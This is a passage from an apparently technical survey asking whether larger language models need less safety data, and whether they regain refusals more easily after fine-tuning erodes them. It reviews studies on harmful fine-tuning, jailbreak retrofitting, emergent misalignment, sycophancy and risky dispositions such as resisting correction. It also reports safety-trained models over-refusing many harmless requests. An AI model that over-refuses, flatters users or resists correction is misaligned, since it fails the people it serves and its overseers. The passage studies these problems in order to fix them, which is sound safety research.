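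- **The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.** For some μ > 0, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*) at every step. The gradient therefore can't vanish while the loss is still above its minimum, so training never stalls early.

With a step size η of at most 1/(ℓr), each step multiplies the remaining loss L − L* by at most 1 − μη. To bring it from L₀ − L* to below ε, a sufficient number of steps is

r × (ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*)/ε).

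Zhang and colleagues conclude that the speed of convergence depends on the effective rank r, not on the size of the model.

The proof is valid, but the low rank does nothing to make the rate independent of size. At one point the proof has to bound the curvature along the gradient g, and it uses the sum of the eigenvalues:

gᵀHg ≤ tr(H)‖g‖² ≤ ℓr‖g‖².

No direction can curve more than the largest eigenvalue allows, so gᵀHg ≤ ℓ‖g‖² holds whatever the rank. With this tighter bound, the step size can rise to 1/ℓ and the number of steps falls to

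(ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*)/ε).

This is the standard result for gradient descent under the same smoothness and Polyak–Łojasiewicz conditions. It also has no term for the number of weights, and it applies even if the curvature has full rank. With ℓ/μ = 10 and a hundredfold reduction in the remaining loss, the standard bound gives about 46 steps, while the theorem with r = 20 gives about 921. Assuming a low rank only limits how much worse the theorem's bound is than the standard one. Effective rank matters more for methods that estimate the gradient from random changes to the weights, such as the evolution strategies in Latif and colleagues' repair, because their noise spreads over every direction.

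The bound does not include the number of weights, but it can still depend on model size, because the theorem does not require ℓ, μ, r and the starting loss to be the same at 7 and 70 billion parameters. If ℓ/μ were four times as large in the bigger model, the bound would be too.

The theorem also doesn't address why so few examples can be enough. It concerns the number of training steps and the loss on the training data, not the number of examples or the answers to unseen requests. It would apply equally well to a model that memorised one refusal and went on answering every other harmful request. In the toy model, a correction carries over from one request to another through the similarity of their representations, which the theorem doesn't include.

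The gradient spectra and Fisher matrices all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the number of directions changes with model size. Zhang and colleagues tested their repair on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but they give no spectra for the larger two. The nearest evidence comes from activations in models whose safety training is intact, and it suggests that larger models have more directions. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing a single direction suppressed most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 models but few of them at 8 and 14 billion parameters. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support more refusal directions.

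The directions that switch off refusals in a model with intact safety are not necessarily the ones a repair has to change, so neither result refutes the third premise. A repair that has to change more directions also may not need more examples. If a larger model represents harmful requests with more directions but in an equally consistent pattern, one refusal can still correct all of them together. More examples would be needed if the extra directions belonged to different kinds of harm, because a refusal about fraud would then do little to make the model refuse a request about malware.

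## Whether larger models need less safety data in the first place

Training models of several sizes on similar safety data tests the effect of size more directly than looking at gradients does. Most such experiments use models that never lost their ability to refuse harmful requests, so they measure how much data it takes to teach or strengthen a safe behaviour rather than to restore one.

### Four meanings of "less data"

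A claim that larger models need less safety data can mean that they need fewer safety examples, a smaller share of safety examples in the training mix, fewer training steps (weight updates) or less compute. The number of examples matters to whoever has to write them, their share matters to a provider who mixes them into a customer's data, and compute matters to whoever pays for the hardware.

Suppose a dataset has n safety examples and m others, with an average of T tokens each. Training makes E passes through it in batches of b, and the model has N parameters. Then

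share = n / (n + m),

steps = E(n + m) / b,

compute ≈ 6NTE(n + m).

The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations that training needs per parameter per token. In the invented example below, both models reach the same level of safety after one pass in batches of 16, with 200 tokens per training example.

| | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 1,000 | 500 |
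| Other examples | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of safety examples | 10% | 25% |
| Steps | 625 | 125 |
| Compute (operations) | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 16.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The larger model needs half as many safety examples and a fifth as many training steps, but safety examples must make up 2.5 times as large a share of its training data, and it needs twice the compute. Whether it needs less safety data or more therefore depends on the measure.

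Experiments rarely change only one of these quantities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, adding general data to a fixed number of safety examples lowered their share but also made the dataset larger. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on between 100 and 63,094 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The training schedule stayed the same, so runs with more data generally took more steps and used more compute.

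The number of safety examples needed also depends on the target rate of unsafe answers. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, a Llama-3.1 model gave unsafe answers 2.75% of the time after training on 600 safety examples, 1.85% after 800 and 0.85% after 1,200. Of the amounts tested, 800 was the smallest that brought the rate below 2%, and 1,200 was the smallest that brought it below 1%. Training on 1,800 examples lowered it only to 0.70%.

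### The share of safety data in Llama 3

When Meta developed its Llama 3 models in 2024, it found that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about as safe. It trained both sizes on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data, then measured how often each model answered harmfully and how often it refused a harmless request. The 70B models were also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them, so they lost less helpfulness for the same level of safety. Meta then used different safety mixes for different model sizes.

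This comparison covers only two sizes, but they are the relevant ones for judging whether results from 8B models carry over to models about ten times larger. It doesn't establish that the 70B models needed fewer safety examples, because a smaller share of a larger dataset can contain just as many. Meta also found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity, so the difference between sizes could disappear if one size had better data.

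### The same dataset on small and large models

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, studied the number of examples instead. They wanted to make models that already had safety training more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They used the instruct versions of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B).

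They collected each model's unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests and paired each one with a safe answer from an unrelated model. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The test requests covered topics and disguises that were not in the training data.

Three models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 examples. Only Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily as the dataset grew. Before this training, the larger model in each family was clearly safer than the smaller one, but once training began, family mattered more than size. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after 1,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the published descriptions of the two families that explained the difference.

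The training settings make it hard to isolate the effect of model size. The smaller models trained in batches of 8 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and the larger ones in batches of 64 at 10⁻⁶. One pass through 2,000 examples therefore gave the smaller models 250 updates and the larger ones about 31. The larger models also cost more to train on a similar amount of data. The longest main run took 1.59 GPU-hours (about $3) for a small model and 10.23 GPU-hours (about $20) for a large one.

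Over-refusal limited how much safety data Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, could use. The model began to refuse many more harmless requests after 2,000 examples, and the rate passed 20% near 4,000, while the other three models barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B developed the same problem only with much larger datasets. At 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of a broad set of harmless requests and 70% of a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 examples.

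This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that larger models strike a better balance between safety and helpfulness. The training data may explain the difference. Meta also trained its models to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained only on harmful requests. If a larger model learns more from each example, it may also learn faster to refuse everything that sounds dangerous, unless harmless examples counteract this.

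The trend with model size could also depend on the training method, even with the same models and data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages, and the advantage of staging grew with size across three Qwen3 models. After staged training on half of a set of 45,175 pairs, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 24.4% of the time on average, compared with 58.5% after ordinary DPO on all of them.

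### Examples to target across seven model sizes

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured the number of examples directly, using the same recipe for every model size. Canale preregistered this pilot study, fixing the protocol, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the results before scoring any model on the test questions. The study used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in their base versions, which are pretrained but have not had safety training.

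Apart from a planted backdoor, the pilot covered three kinds of unwanted answer:

| Risk | Test | Target |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize | At most 10% false |
| Risky dispositions | Questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction, such as whether the model would want to run a small country | At most 5% risky |
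| Sycophancy | Questions that follow an introduction in which the user takes a side | At most 55% in agreement with the user |

Every question had two possible answers, labelled A and B, and the test compared the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. For false answers and risky dispositions, the training examples taught the model to choose the true or safe answer. For sycophancy, they taught it to give the answer it would have given without the user's introduction.

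Canale trained a rank-16 LoRA on a compressed copy of each model, with the same learning rate, batches of 32 and a single pass through the data. Canale tested each model before training, after 32 and 64 examples, and at intervals after that. The number of examples to target was the first count at which a model met the target and still met it at the next test. A result counted only if the model's MMLU score had dropped by no more than two points, so a model could not meet the target by losing its general abilities. Canale ran each size with three random seeds, except the 72B model, which had one run.

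The analysis fitted a power law, D = aNᵝ, where D is the number of examples needed and N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large needs a tenth as many examples if β = −1 and the same number if β = 0. The compute per example is proportional to the model's size, so the total compute needed to reach the target grows as Nᵝ⁺¹.

| Risk | Examples | Compute | Examples at ten times the size | Compute at ten times the size |
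|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | N^−1.05 | N^−0.05 | 91% fewer | 11% less |
| Risky dispositions | N^−0.52 | N^0.48 | 70% fewer | 3.0 times as much |
| Sycophancy | N^−0.11 | N^0.89 | 22% fewer | 7.8 times as much |

For risky dispositions, if a small model needs 1,000 examples, a model ten times as large needs about 300, because 10^−0.52 is about 0.30. Each example takes ten times as much compute on the larger model, so the total is 0.30 × 10, or about three times the small model's compute. The 95% interval is 60% to 77% fewer examples and 2.3 to 4.0 times the compute.

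Canale classifies both false answers and risky dispositions as cases in which "scaling helps". The label applies when the compute needed for correction grows clearly more slowly than the model, even if it grows. These corrections would therefore take a shrinking share of a safety budget that rises in proportion to model size, though correcting a larger model would still take a larger share of a fixed computing budget.

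The result for sycophancy was undetermined. Canale widened the interval used for this verdict because the study tested several risks at once, and it ranged from 67% fewer examples to 86% more for a tenfold increase in model size. Much of the uncertainty came from the single 72B run, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the 14B and 32B models. Canale later added two runs at 72B, outside the registered plan, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs included, the estimate became 32% fewer examples per tenfold increase, but the result was still undetermined.

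Larger models were also more sycophantic to begin with. Models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. Yet most of the larger models did not need more examples than the smaller ones, so a model with a high rate of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily need a lot of data.

### Where the saving comes from

Part of the saving on false answers comes from an easier starting point. Before training, the 0.5B model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the 72B model 12%. To reach the target of 10%, the smallest model had to improve by 43 percentage points and the largest by only two. Canale therefore also counted the examples needed to halve each model's own starting rate. By this measure, a tenfold increase in size saved 63% of the examples rather than 88%, and the interval extended to no saving at all. (The 88% differs slightly from the 91% in the table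 because this check did not require a second successful test.)

The models started with between 37% and 48% risky answers, with little relation to size, and the trend for risky dispositions hardly changed with a relative target. These results are therefore the better evidence that larger models learn more from each example.

The smallest model, at 0.5B, contributes to both trends. It met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because it lost too much general ability during the correction. The analysis treats each failed run as needing more examples than it contained, which makes the fitted line steeper. Leaving out the smaller models better shows what happens at the sizes people deploy. The next table converts Canale's estimates for different ranges of model size into the change in the number of examples needed when size increases tenfold.

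| Estimate | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, 0.5B to 72B | 91% fewer | 70% fewer |
| 3B to 72B | 85% fewer | 49% fewer |
| 7B to 72B | 57% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Slope at 72B, from a curved fit | 41% more | 2% fewer |

The row for 7B to 72B matters most for restoration, since nearly all the repairs so far used models at the bottom of that range. Its 95% interval runs from 13% to 75% fewer examples for risky dispositions, and from 88% fewer to 55% more for false answers. The curved fit implies that the reduction disappears by 72B, but its intervals are also wide. None of these narrower estimates was part of the registered plan.

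Canale also gives a mathematical reason why a saving might shrink with size. Suppose that the examples needed are a sum of several parts, D = Σ aᵢN^βᵢ, with positive aᵢ. The slope at any size, on logarithmic scales, is the average of the βᵢ, weighted by how much of D each part contributes. It changes with size according to

d(slope) / d(ln N) = the weighted variance of the βᵢ ≥ 0.

The slope can therefore only rise, because the parts that shrink fastest soon make up little of the total. As an invented example, suppose a model with N billion parameters needs D = 500/N + 20 examples. A 0.5B model then needs 1,020 examples, a 5B model 120 and a 50B model 30. A power law fitted to the first two points would predict only 14 for the 50B model. Estimates from small models would then underestimate how much data large ones need. This conclusion depends on the sum being the right description, and it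 can reverse if some difficulties level off or vanish as models grow.

### From two-choice answers to refusals

None of these corrections taught a model to refuse a harmful request. Canale tried jailbreaks with fixed templates during development but dropped them before registering the study. Choosing between two letters is also much simpler than writing a refusal, and some of the training may have taught the models to handle the format. The pilot set no limit on over-refusal either, because a two-choice question gives the model no way to refuse.

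The pilot's models had no earlier safety training to recover. Tests of internal activations suggest that a model whose safety training has been eroded by fine-tuning probably keeps some of what it learned, so it could need far fewer examples than a base model. The pilot can't show whether that advantage grows with model size.

The pilot also can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of training steps. With one pass and a fixed batch size, a run with half as many examples has half as many updates. A larger model might need fewer updates but the same variety of examples, or the reverse. The distinction matters because the two numbers can differ, as in Zhang and colleagues' repair, which made ten updates with a single example. Training models of different sizes on a fixed set of examples for varying numbers of passes would help separate the two effects.

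Training may not be a provider's main expense. For models of 3B parameters or more, testing took between 45% and 71% of the pilot's GPU time. The compute figures exclude testing and the work of finding the failures to correct. If testing costs grow in proportion to model size, using fewer training examples would have little effect on the total bill.

### A second model family, and spam classifiers

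Canale repeated the tests of false answers and risky dispositions on the base versions of Qwen3, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The number of examples needed scaled as N^−1.53 for false answers and N^−0.70 for dispositions, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 97% fewer examples for false answers and 80% fewer for dispositions. Both findings replicated under the rule set in advance.

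The trend for dispositions looked stronger than the trend for false answers before the checks, but weaker after them. The trend for false answers held up with a relative target and without the smallest model. The trend for dispositions depended on the 0.6B model, which never met the target because it lost too much general ability. Without that model, the saving fell from 80% to 29%, with an interval that included zero. Across both families, the clearest finding is that models below about one billion parameters are hard to correct without damaging them. The evidence that a 70B model needs fewer examples than a 7B model is much weaker.

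Canale's reanalysis of older data gives a similar split between examples and compute. Howe and colleagues had trained Pythia models, a family built for research on model size, as classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then trained them further on inputs that an automated attack had altered to fool them. For each of eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale worked out how much of this further training was needed before the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

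For spam, the number of examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, while compute grew as N^0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed 62% fewer examples but four times the compute. This compute was about 0.3% of that used for pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks also had compute exponents below 1, although one was too uncertain to classify.

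The training recipe changed with size, which probably exaggerates the trend. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks became stronger as training went on. Small models therefore spent more rounds on weak attacks, which may have increased the training they needed. Among the four smallest sizes, which all used the same recipe, compute grew as N^0.25, but the interval for the exponent ran from −0.37 to 0.87. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against a weaker attack instead, no model reached the target against the stronger one.

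### What larger models gain from the same safety data

Another approach is to give models of every size similar safety training and compare the results. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models to stop at regular intervals while writing and label the preceding text as safe or unsafe. Some models learned these labels in both pretraining and later training, and others only in later training.

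Among the models that learned the labels only after pretraining, larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, but at every size they did worse than the models that had also seen the labels in pretraining. At 1.7 billion parameters, they caught 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the others. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from the limited range of situations in post-pretraining data.

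A model that performs better after the same training would usually need less data to reach a given level, although we can't work out how much less from these scores. The result also concerns recognising harm, an ability that Cao and colleagues found eroded models largely keep. A larger model's advantage in recognising harm may therefore help less in restoration, where the model usually needs to relearn to refuse.

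Finished models show the same early gains from size. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 120 models on safety, security and privacy. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only three more points between 4 billion and 27 billion. Scores for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 also levelled off at around 4 billion.

Deniz and colleagues treat the models within each family as differing only in size, and conclude that above this point, how a developer trains a model for safety matters more than how large it is. That assumption is doubtful for Llama 3, because Meta adjusted the safety mix to model size. If smaller models received a larger share of safety data to make up for their size, the scores would understate how much size helps when the data stay the same.

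## Whether larger models recover more easily after erosion

Canale's results suggest that larger models can need fewer examples to learn a safer answer, but those models had no safety training to lose. Recovery after erosion might follow the same pattern, or it might not depend on size, for instance if one or two refusals are enough for any model. It may also be impossible to tell from the published experiments, because they gave models of every size the same amount of data or compared models with different amounts of damage.

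### One refusal at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each, then repaired each model with a single safety example. All three repairs converged within ten epochs. They concluded that the speed of recovery does not depend on model size.

This result is evidence that larger models don't need much more safety data. If a 70B model needed ten times as much as a 7B model, one example would probably not have repaired it. But the experiment can't show whether larger models need less data than smaller ones, because no repair can use fewer than one example. A larger model could only show an advantage in some other way, such as recovering after fewer updates or learning more from a poorly chosen example.

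Poorly chosen examples would be a good way to test whether larger models generalise further from one example. On the 7B model, the malware refusal left an ASR of 16.4%. If the same refusal brought the 70B model's ASR down to 5%, that would be evidence that larger models do generalise further, but Zhang and colleagues compared topics only on the 7B model.

Counting updates is less reliable, because the same learning rate can have a stronger effect on a larger model. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, initially moves each weight by about the learning rate η, however small its gradient. If a layer has d inputs x₁ to x_d, one of its outputs can then change by up to

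η(|x₁| + … + |x_d|).

This sum grows with the width of the layer. Llama-2 is 4,096 units wide at 7B and 8,192 at 70B, so an update at the same learning rate could have about twice the effect on each layer of the larger model. Zhang and colleagues list one learning rate for all their repairs. If the 70B model had recovered in half as many updates, the larger effect of each update might have been the reason.

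### GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found a large difference between model sizes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Both datasets caused emergent misalignment. They then trained the misaligned models on an equal number of correct trivia answers or secure programs.

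The test had 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and only the worst of the ten counted. The table gives the average scores and the recovered share calculated from them.

| Data | Model | Original | Misaligned | Realigned | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
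| Trivia | Full | 1.29 | 4.20 | 1.72 | 85% |
| Trivia | Mini | 1.32 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 14% |
| Trivia | Nano | 1.27 | 3.93 | 3.38 | 21% |
| Code | Full | 1.29 | 2.66 | 1.69 | 71% |
| Code | Mini | 1.32 | 3.23 | 2.28 | 50% |
| Code | Nano | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.94 | −16% |

The full model recovered the largest share of what it had lost on both datasets, even though on trivia it had also lost the most. On code, the full model and mini improved by almost the same amount, 0.97 and 0.95 points, but mini's share is lower because it had lost more.

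The results for nano are hard to interpret. Its learning-rate multiplier was 0.1, versus 2 for the other two models, so the correction may have been too weak, though the same setting was enough to misalign nano badly on trivia. On code, nano initially lost only 0.58 points, and its slight further decline could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

That leaves the comparison between the full and mini models, which used the same settings. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size, and the two may also differ in their original training. Vaugrante and colleagues report only one fine-tuned model for each combination of size and data, so their significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. The researchers say only that realignment could depend on size.

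Scoring the worst of ten answers probably exaggerates the gap. If a model answers harmfully with probability q, and its ten answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

Suppose, as an invented example, that q rises from 0 to 50% in two models, and that repair lowers it to 2% in the first and 10% in the second. The first has recovered 96% of the loss and the second 80%. If the models are scored by the worst of ten answers instead, both are at 99.9% before repair, and repair lowers the first to 18% and the second to 65%. They then appear to have recovered 82% and 35% of the loss.

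Another test in the study suggests that the smaller models recovered more than the table implies. Vaugrante and colleagues described hypothetical situations and asked the models to choose between a good and a bad course of action. Averaged over the three sizes, the trivia models chose the bad one in 0% of cases originally, 92% after the wrong answers and 9% after the correct ones. That is a recovery of 90%, compared with 44% for the average harmfulness score.

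Small models can also recover fully in other settings. Tennant and colleagues misaligned Llama-3.1-8B by training it on dangerous medical advice, and further training on optimistic writing about AI brought it back to roughly its original level on their questions. Mini's poor result on trivia may therefore be partly due to the data or the scoring. Training each model on the same number of corrective examples, whether 800 or 6,000, can show which model recovered further, but not how few examples each needed.

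### STAR-1 and models trained to reason

The widest range of sizes comes from reasoning models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by its R1 model.

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with reasoning about the relevant safety policy and a safe answer. Wang and colleagues selected them from about 41,000 candidates. They trained every model for five epochs in batches of 128, or about 40 updates, with the same default learning rate. They measured safety on four benchmarks, with Llama Guard as the judge. The next table restates their results in terms of unsafe answers. The last three columns give the share of unsafe answers that the training removed, on average and on two of the benchmarks.

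| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Removed: average | Removed: WildJailbreak | Removed: WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 85% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 88% | 85% | 58% |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5% | 4.4% | 88% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6% | 3.9% | 88% | 85% | 58% |

The effect of size depends on how one measures recovery. The 1.5B model improved by 54.5 points and the 32B model by 27.7, but the 32B model ended with less than half as many unsafe answers. From 7B upwards, the training removed the same share of unsafe answers at every size. Wang and colleagues describe the shrinking gains as a diminishing return because larger models were already safer, but a model that starts with half as many unsafe answers can't improve by as many points.

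The constant average also hides opposite trends. WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised, gives the fairest comparison because all five models started with between 40% and 50% unsafe answers. On this test, larger models did better up to 8B, with little change beyond that. The 1.5B and 8B models both started at 46.8%. After training, the 1.5B model gave 38 unsafe answers out of 250 and the 8B model gave 18, although the two come from different families. The 32B model still gave 16.

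On WildChat, which uses conversations from real users, the training removed a smaller share of unsafe answers from the larger models. Errors by the judge may partly explain this. Suppose it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers as unsafe. A perfect repair would then appear to reduce unsafe answers from 47% to 5% in a badly damaged model, a drop of 89%, but from 20% to 5% in a mildly damaged one, a drop of 75%. The recovered share would correct for this, but calculating it requires the model's original rate of unsafe answers.

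Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, point out that DeepSeek did not build its distilled models from safety-trained ones, so the distilled models have no earlier safe version to compare against. Wang and colleagues compare them with the Instruct models of the same sizes, which are related models but not earlier versions. STAR-1 may therefore have mostly taught the models to refuse, rather than restoring safety they had lost.

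The difference may matter less than it seems, because the reasoning models could already refuse to some extent. When Li and colleagues added example refusals to the prompt, without any training, harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 29% to 1% for both the 7B and 8B models. Removing the neurons most involved in reasoning also made both models safer, while removing random neurons did not. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training hides a model's safety mechanisms instead of deleting them. Given how DeepSeek built these models, such mechanisms would have to come from pretraining or the reasoning data.

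### Less data and plainer data

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data at two model sizes, using SafeChain, an earlier dataset with 40,000 examples. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers.

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3 | 93.3 |

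Forty times as much SafeChain data added only 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. Both models reached a target of 90% safe answers with 1,000 STAR-1 examples, but neither did with 40,000 SafeChain examples, so data quality mattered far more than model size. SafeChain also brought both models to nearly the same level from different starting points. It may have taught each model to be about as safe as the answers in the dataset, in which case the model that started out less safe was bound to gain more.

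Model size had a much clearer effect when the models were trained on STAR-1 without its reasoning. This left only the final answers, which are more like the short refusals used in most repairs. Safe answers reached 54.1% for the 1.5B model, 79.2% for the 7B model and 89.5% for the 8B model. Training had removed 29%, 62% and 76% of the unsafe answers, respectively. The 1.5B and 7B models both belong to the Qwen family, so this is good evidence that a 7B model can learn more than a 1.5B model from the same simple examples. Wang and colleagues did not run this test on the 14B and 32B models.

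Some of these gains may have come from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that two models trained on STAR-1 answered, on average, only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Comparing model sizes by safety alone can therefore favour a model that refuses more requests of every kind.

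### Models that supply their own safety data

A larger model can also be a better teacher for itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used two copies of each reasoning model. One copy stays frozen and receives an instruction to refuse the harmful request. The other copy writes an answer without seeing the instruction. At every token, training brings the second copy's probabilities S closer to the frozen copy's probabilities T by minimising

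½D(T ‖ S) + ½D(S ‖ T),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For harmless requests, the frozen copy receives an instruction to help, which discourages over-refusal.

They compared this with two simpler methods. In ThinkSafe, the model imitates safe answers it wrote earlier when instructed to refuse. In the other method, it imitates SafeChain's answers, which a 70B model wrote. All three methods took their requests from the same pool. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on three benchmarks.

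| Model | Before | On-policy method | ThinkSafe | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 34.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 34.4 |

Larger models recovered further with the on-policy method. The method removed 77% of harmful answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, 92% from the 1.7B model and 93% from the 8B model. In the R1 family, the share removed rose with model size from 56% to 84%. But the Qwen3 1.7B model's over-refusal rate also rose from 0.2% to 11.9%, the largest increase among the five models.

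In the Qwen3 family, SafeChain reversed the trend and helped larger models less. It removed 29% of harmful answers at 0.6B and 18% at 1.7B, and it made the 8B model worse. This fits the idea that a fixed dataset pulls every model towards the dataset's level of safety, which would make a model that starts out safer than the dataset less safe. Larger models may do better under the on-policy method partly because they get better supervision, since each model learned from a frozen copy of itself.

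Fu and colleagues varied the amount of data, but mostly on small models. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-1.5B on 10% to 100% of SafeChain's 40,000 requests, and in another test on 8 to 128 harmful requests with different numbers of harmless ones. The on-policy method beat ThinkSafe at every fraction of SafeChain and in 46 of the 48 small mixes of harmful and harmless requests. These results are useful to someone with few harmful requests, but they don't show whether an 8B model needs fewer than a smaller model does.

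A separate experiment on the wording of the instruction allows a rough comparison of two model sizes. It used 96 harmful requests and 96 to 960 harmless ones. A higher score is better and reflects a combination of safety and a low rate of over-refusal.

| Model | Before | 96 harmful requests | All 40,000 requests | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.8 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 87% |
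| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 80% |

The larger model did not benefit more from the small dataset. However, the two models differ only threefold in size, and for the small dataset Fu and colleagues picked the checkpoint that scored best on the same benchmarks, which inflates both results.

### Unequal damage

The further a model's safety has eroded, the more it has to recover, but the more strongly each safety example corrects it. If the small model in a comparison has eroded further than the large one, the comparison mixes both effects with the effect of size. Fu and colleagues add that their method may help less when earlier training has overwritten more of a model's knowledge about safety.

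Whether damage differs by model size seems to depend on its cause. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned three models with LoRA on ten harmful examples, and all three then refused far less often. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70% for Gemma-2-2B, was between 72% and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, and was about as high for a 14B Qwen model. Models of different sizes may therefore start their recovery from similar ASRs after harmful fine-tuning.

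Reasoning affects model sizes less evenly. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on, which changes their behaviour without changing their weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 5.7 percentage points at 0.6B, 9.1 at 1.7B, 2.5 at 4B and 1.7 at 8B. A repair that lowered the share by two points at every size would recover 22% of the loss at 1.7B and 118% at 8B.

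One could instead damage each model until all reach the same ASR. But models with the same ASR can be damaged to different degrees, as Guo and colleagues' runs on 100 and 5,000 harmless examples showed. If a larger model resists erosion for longer, it will need more harmful training to reach the same ASR, so the repair will have more to undo. A convincing study would compare model sizes both after equal training and at equal ASRs.

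### Three readings of the results

The best evidence that larger models recover more easily comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters. The 7B model learned much more from STAR-1's plain answers than the 1.5B model did, and in the R1 family the on-policy method worked better at 8B than at 1.5B. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.1 mini, which might extend the pattern to larger models, but this is weak evidence because of the scoring and because the models' sizes are undisclosed.

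Above 8B, the results are consistent with size making no difference. STAR-1 worked about equally well at 14B and 32B, and a single refusal example restored Llama-2's safety at 7B, 13B and 70B. However, 1,000 good examples or one very good refusal may be more than any of these models needed, and that surplus would hide any advantage the larger models have.

For refusals lost to ordinary or harmful fine-tuning, I would not choose between those two views on this evidence. Only Zhang and colleagues compared several sizes in that setting, and their design could not detect whether larger models need less data. A better test would repair the same three models with one, three, ten and thirty refusals on a narrow topic such as malware, and measure the ASR on other topics. It would keep the number of updates fixed and tune the learning rate for each size. If the 70B model reached an ASR of 5% with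 one malware refusal and the 7B model needed ten, that would show that larger models need less data to recover.

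## Whether restored safety is as robust as the original

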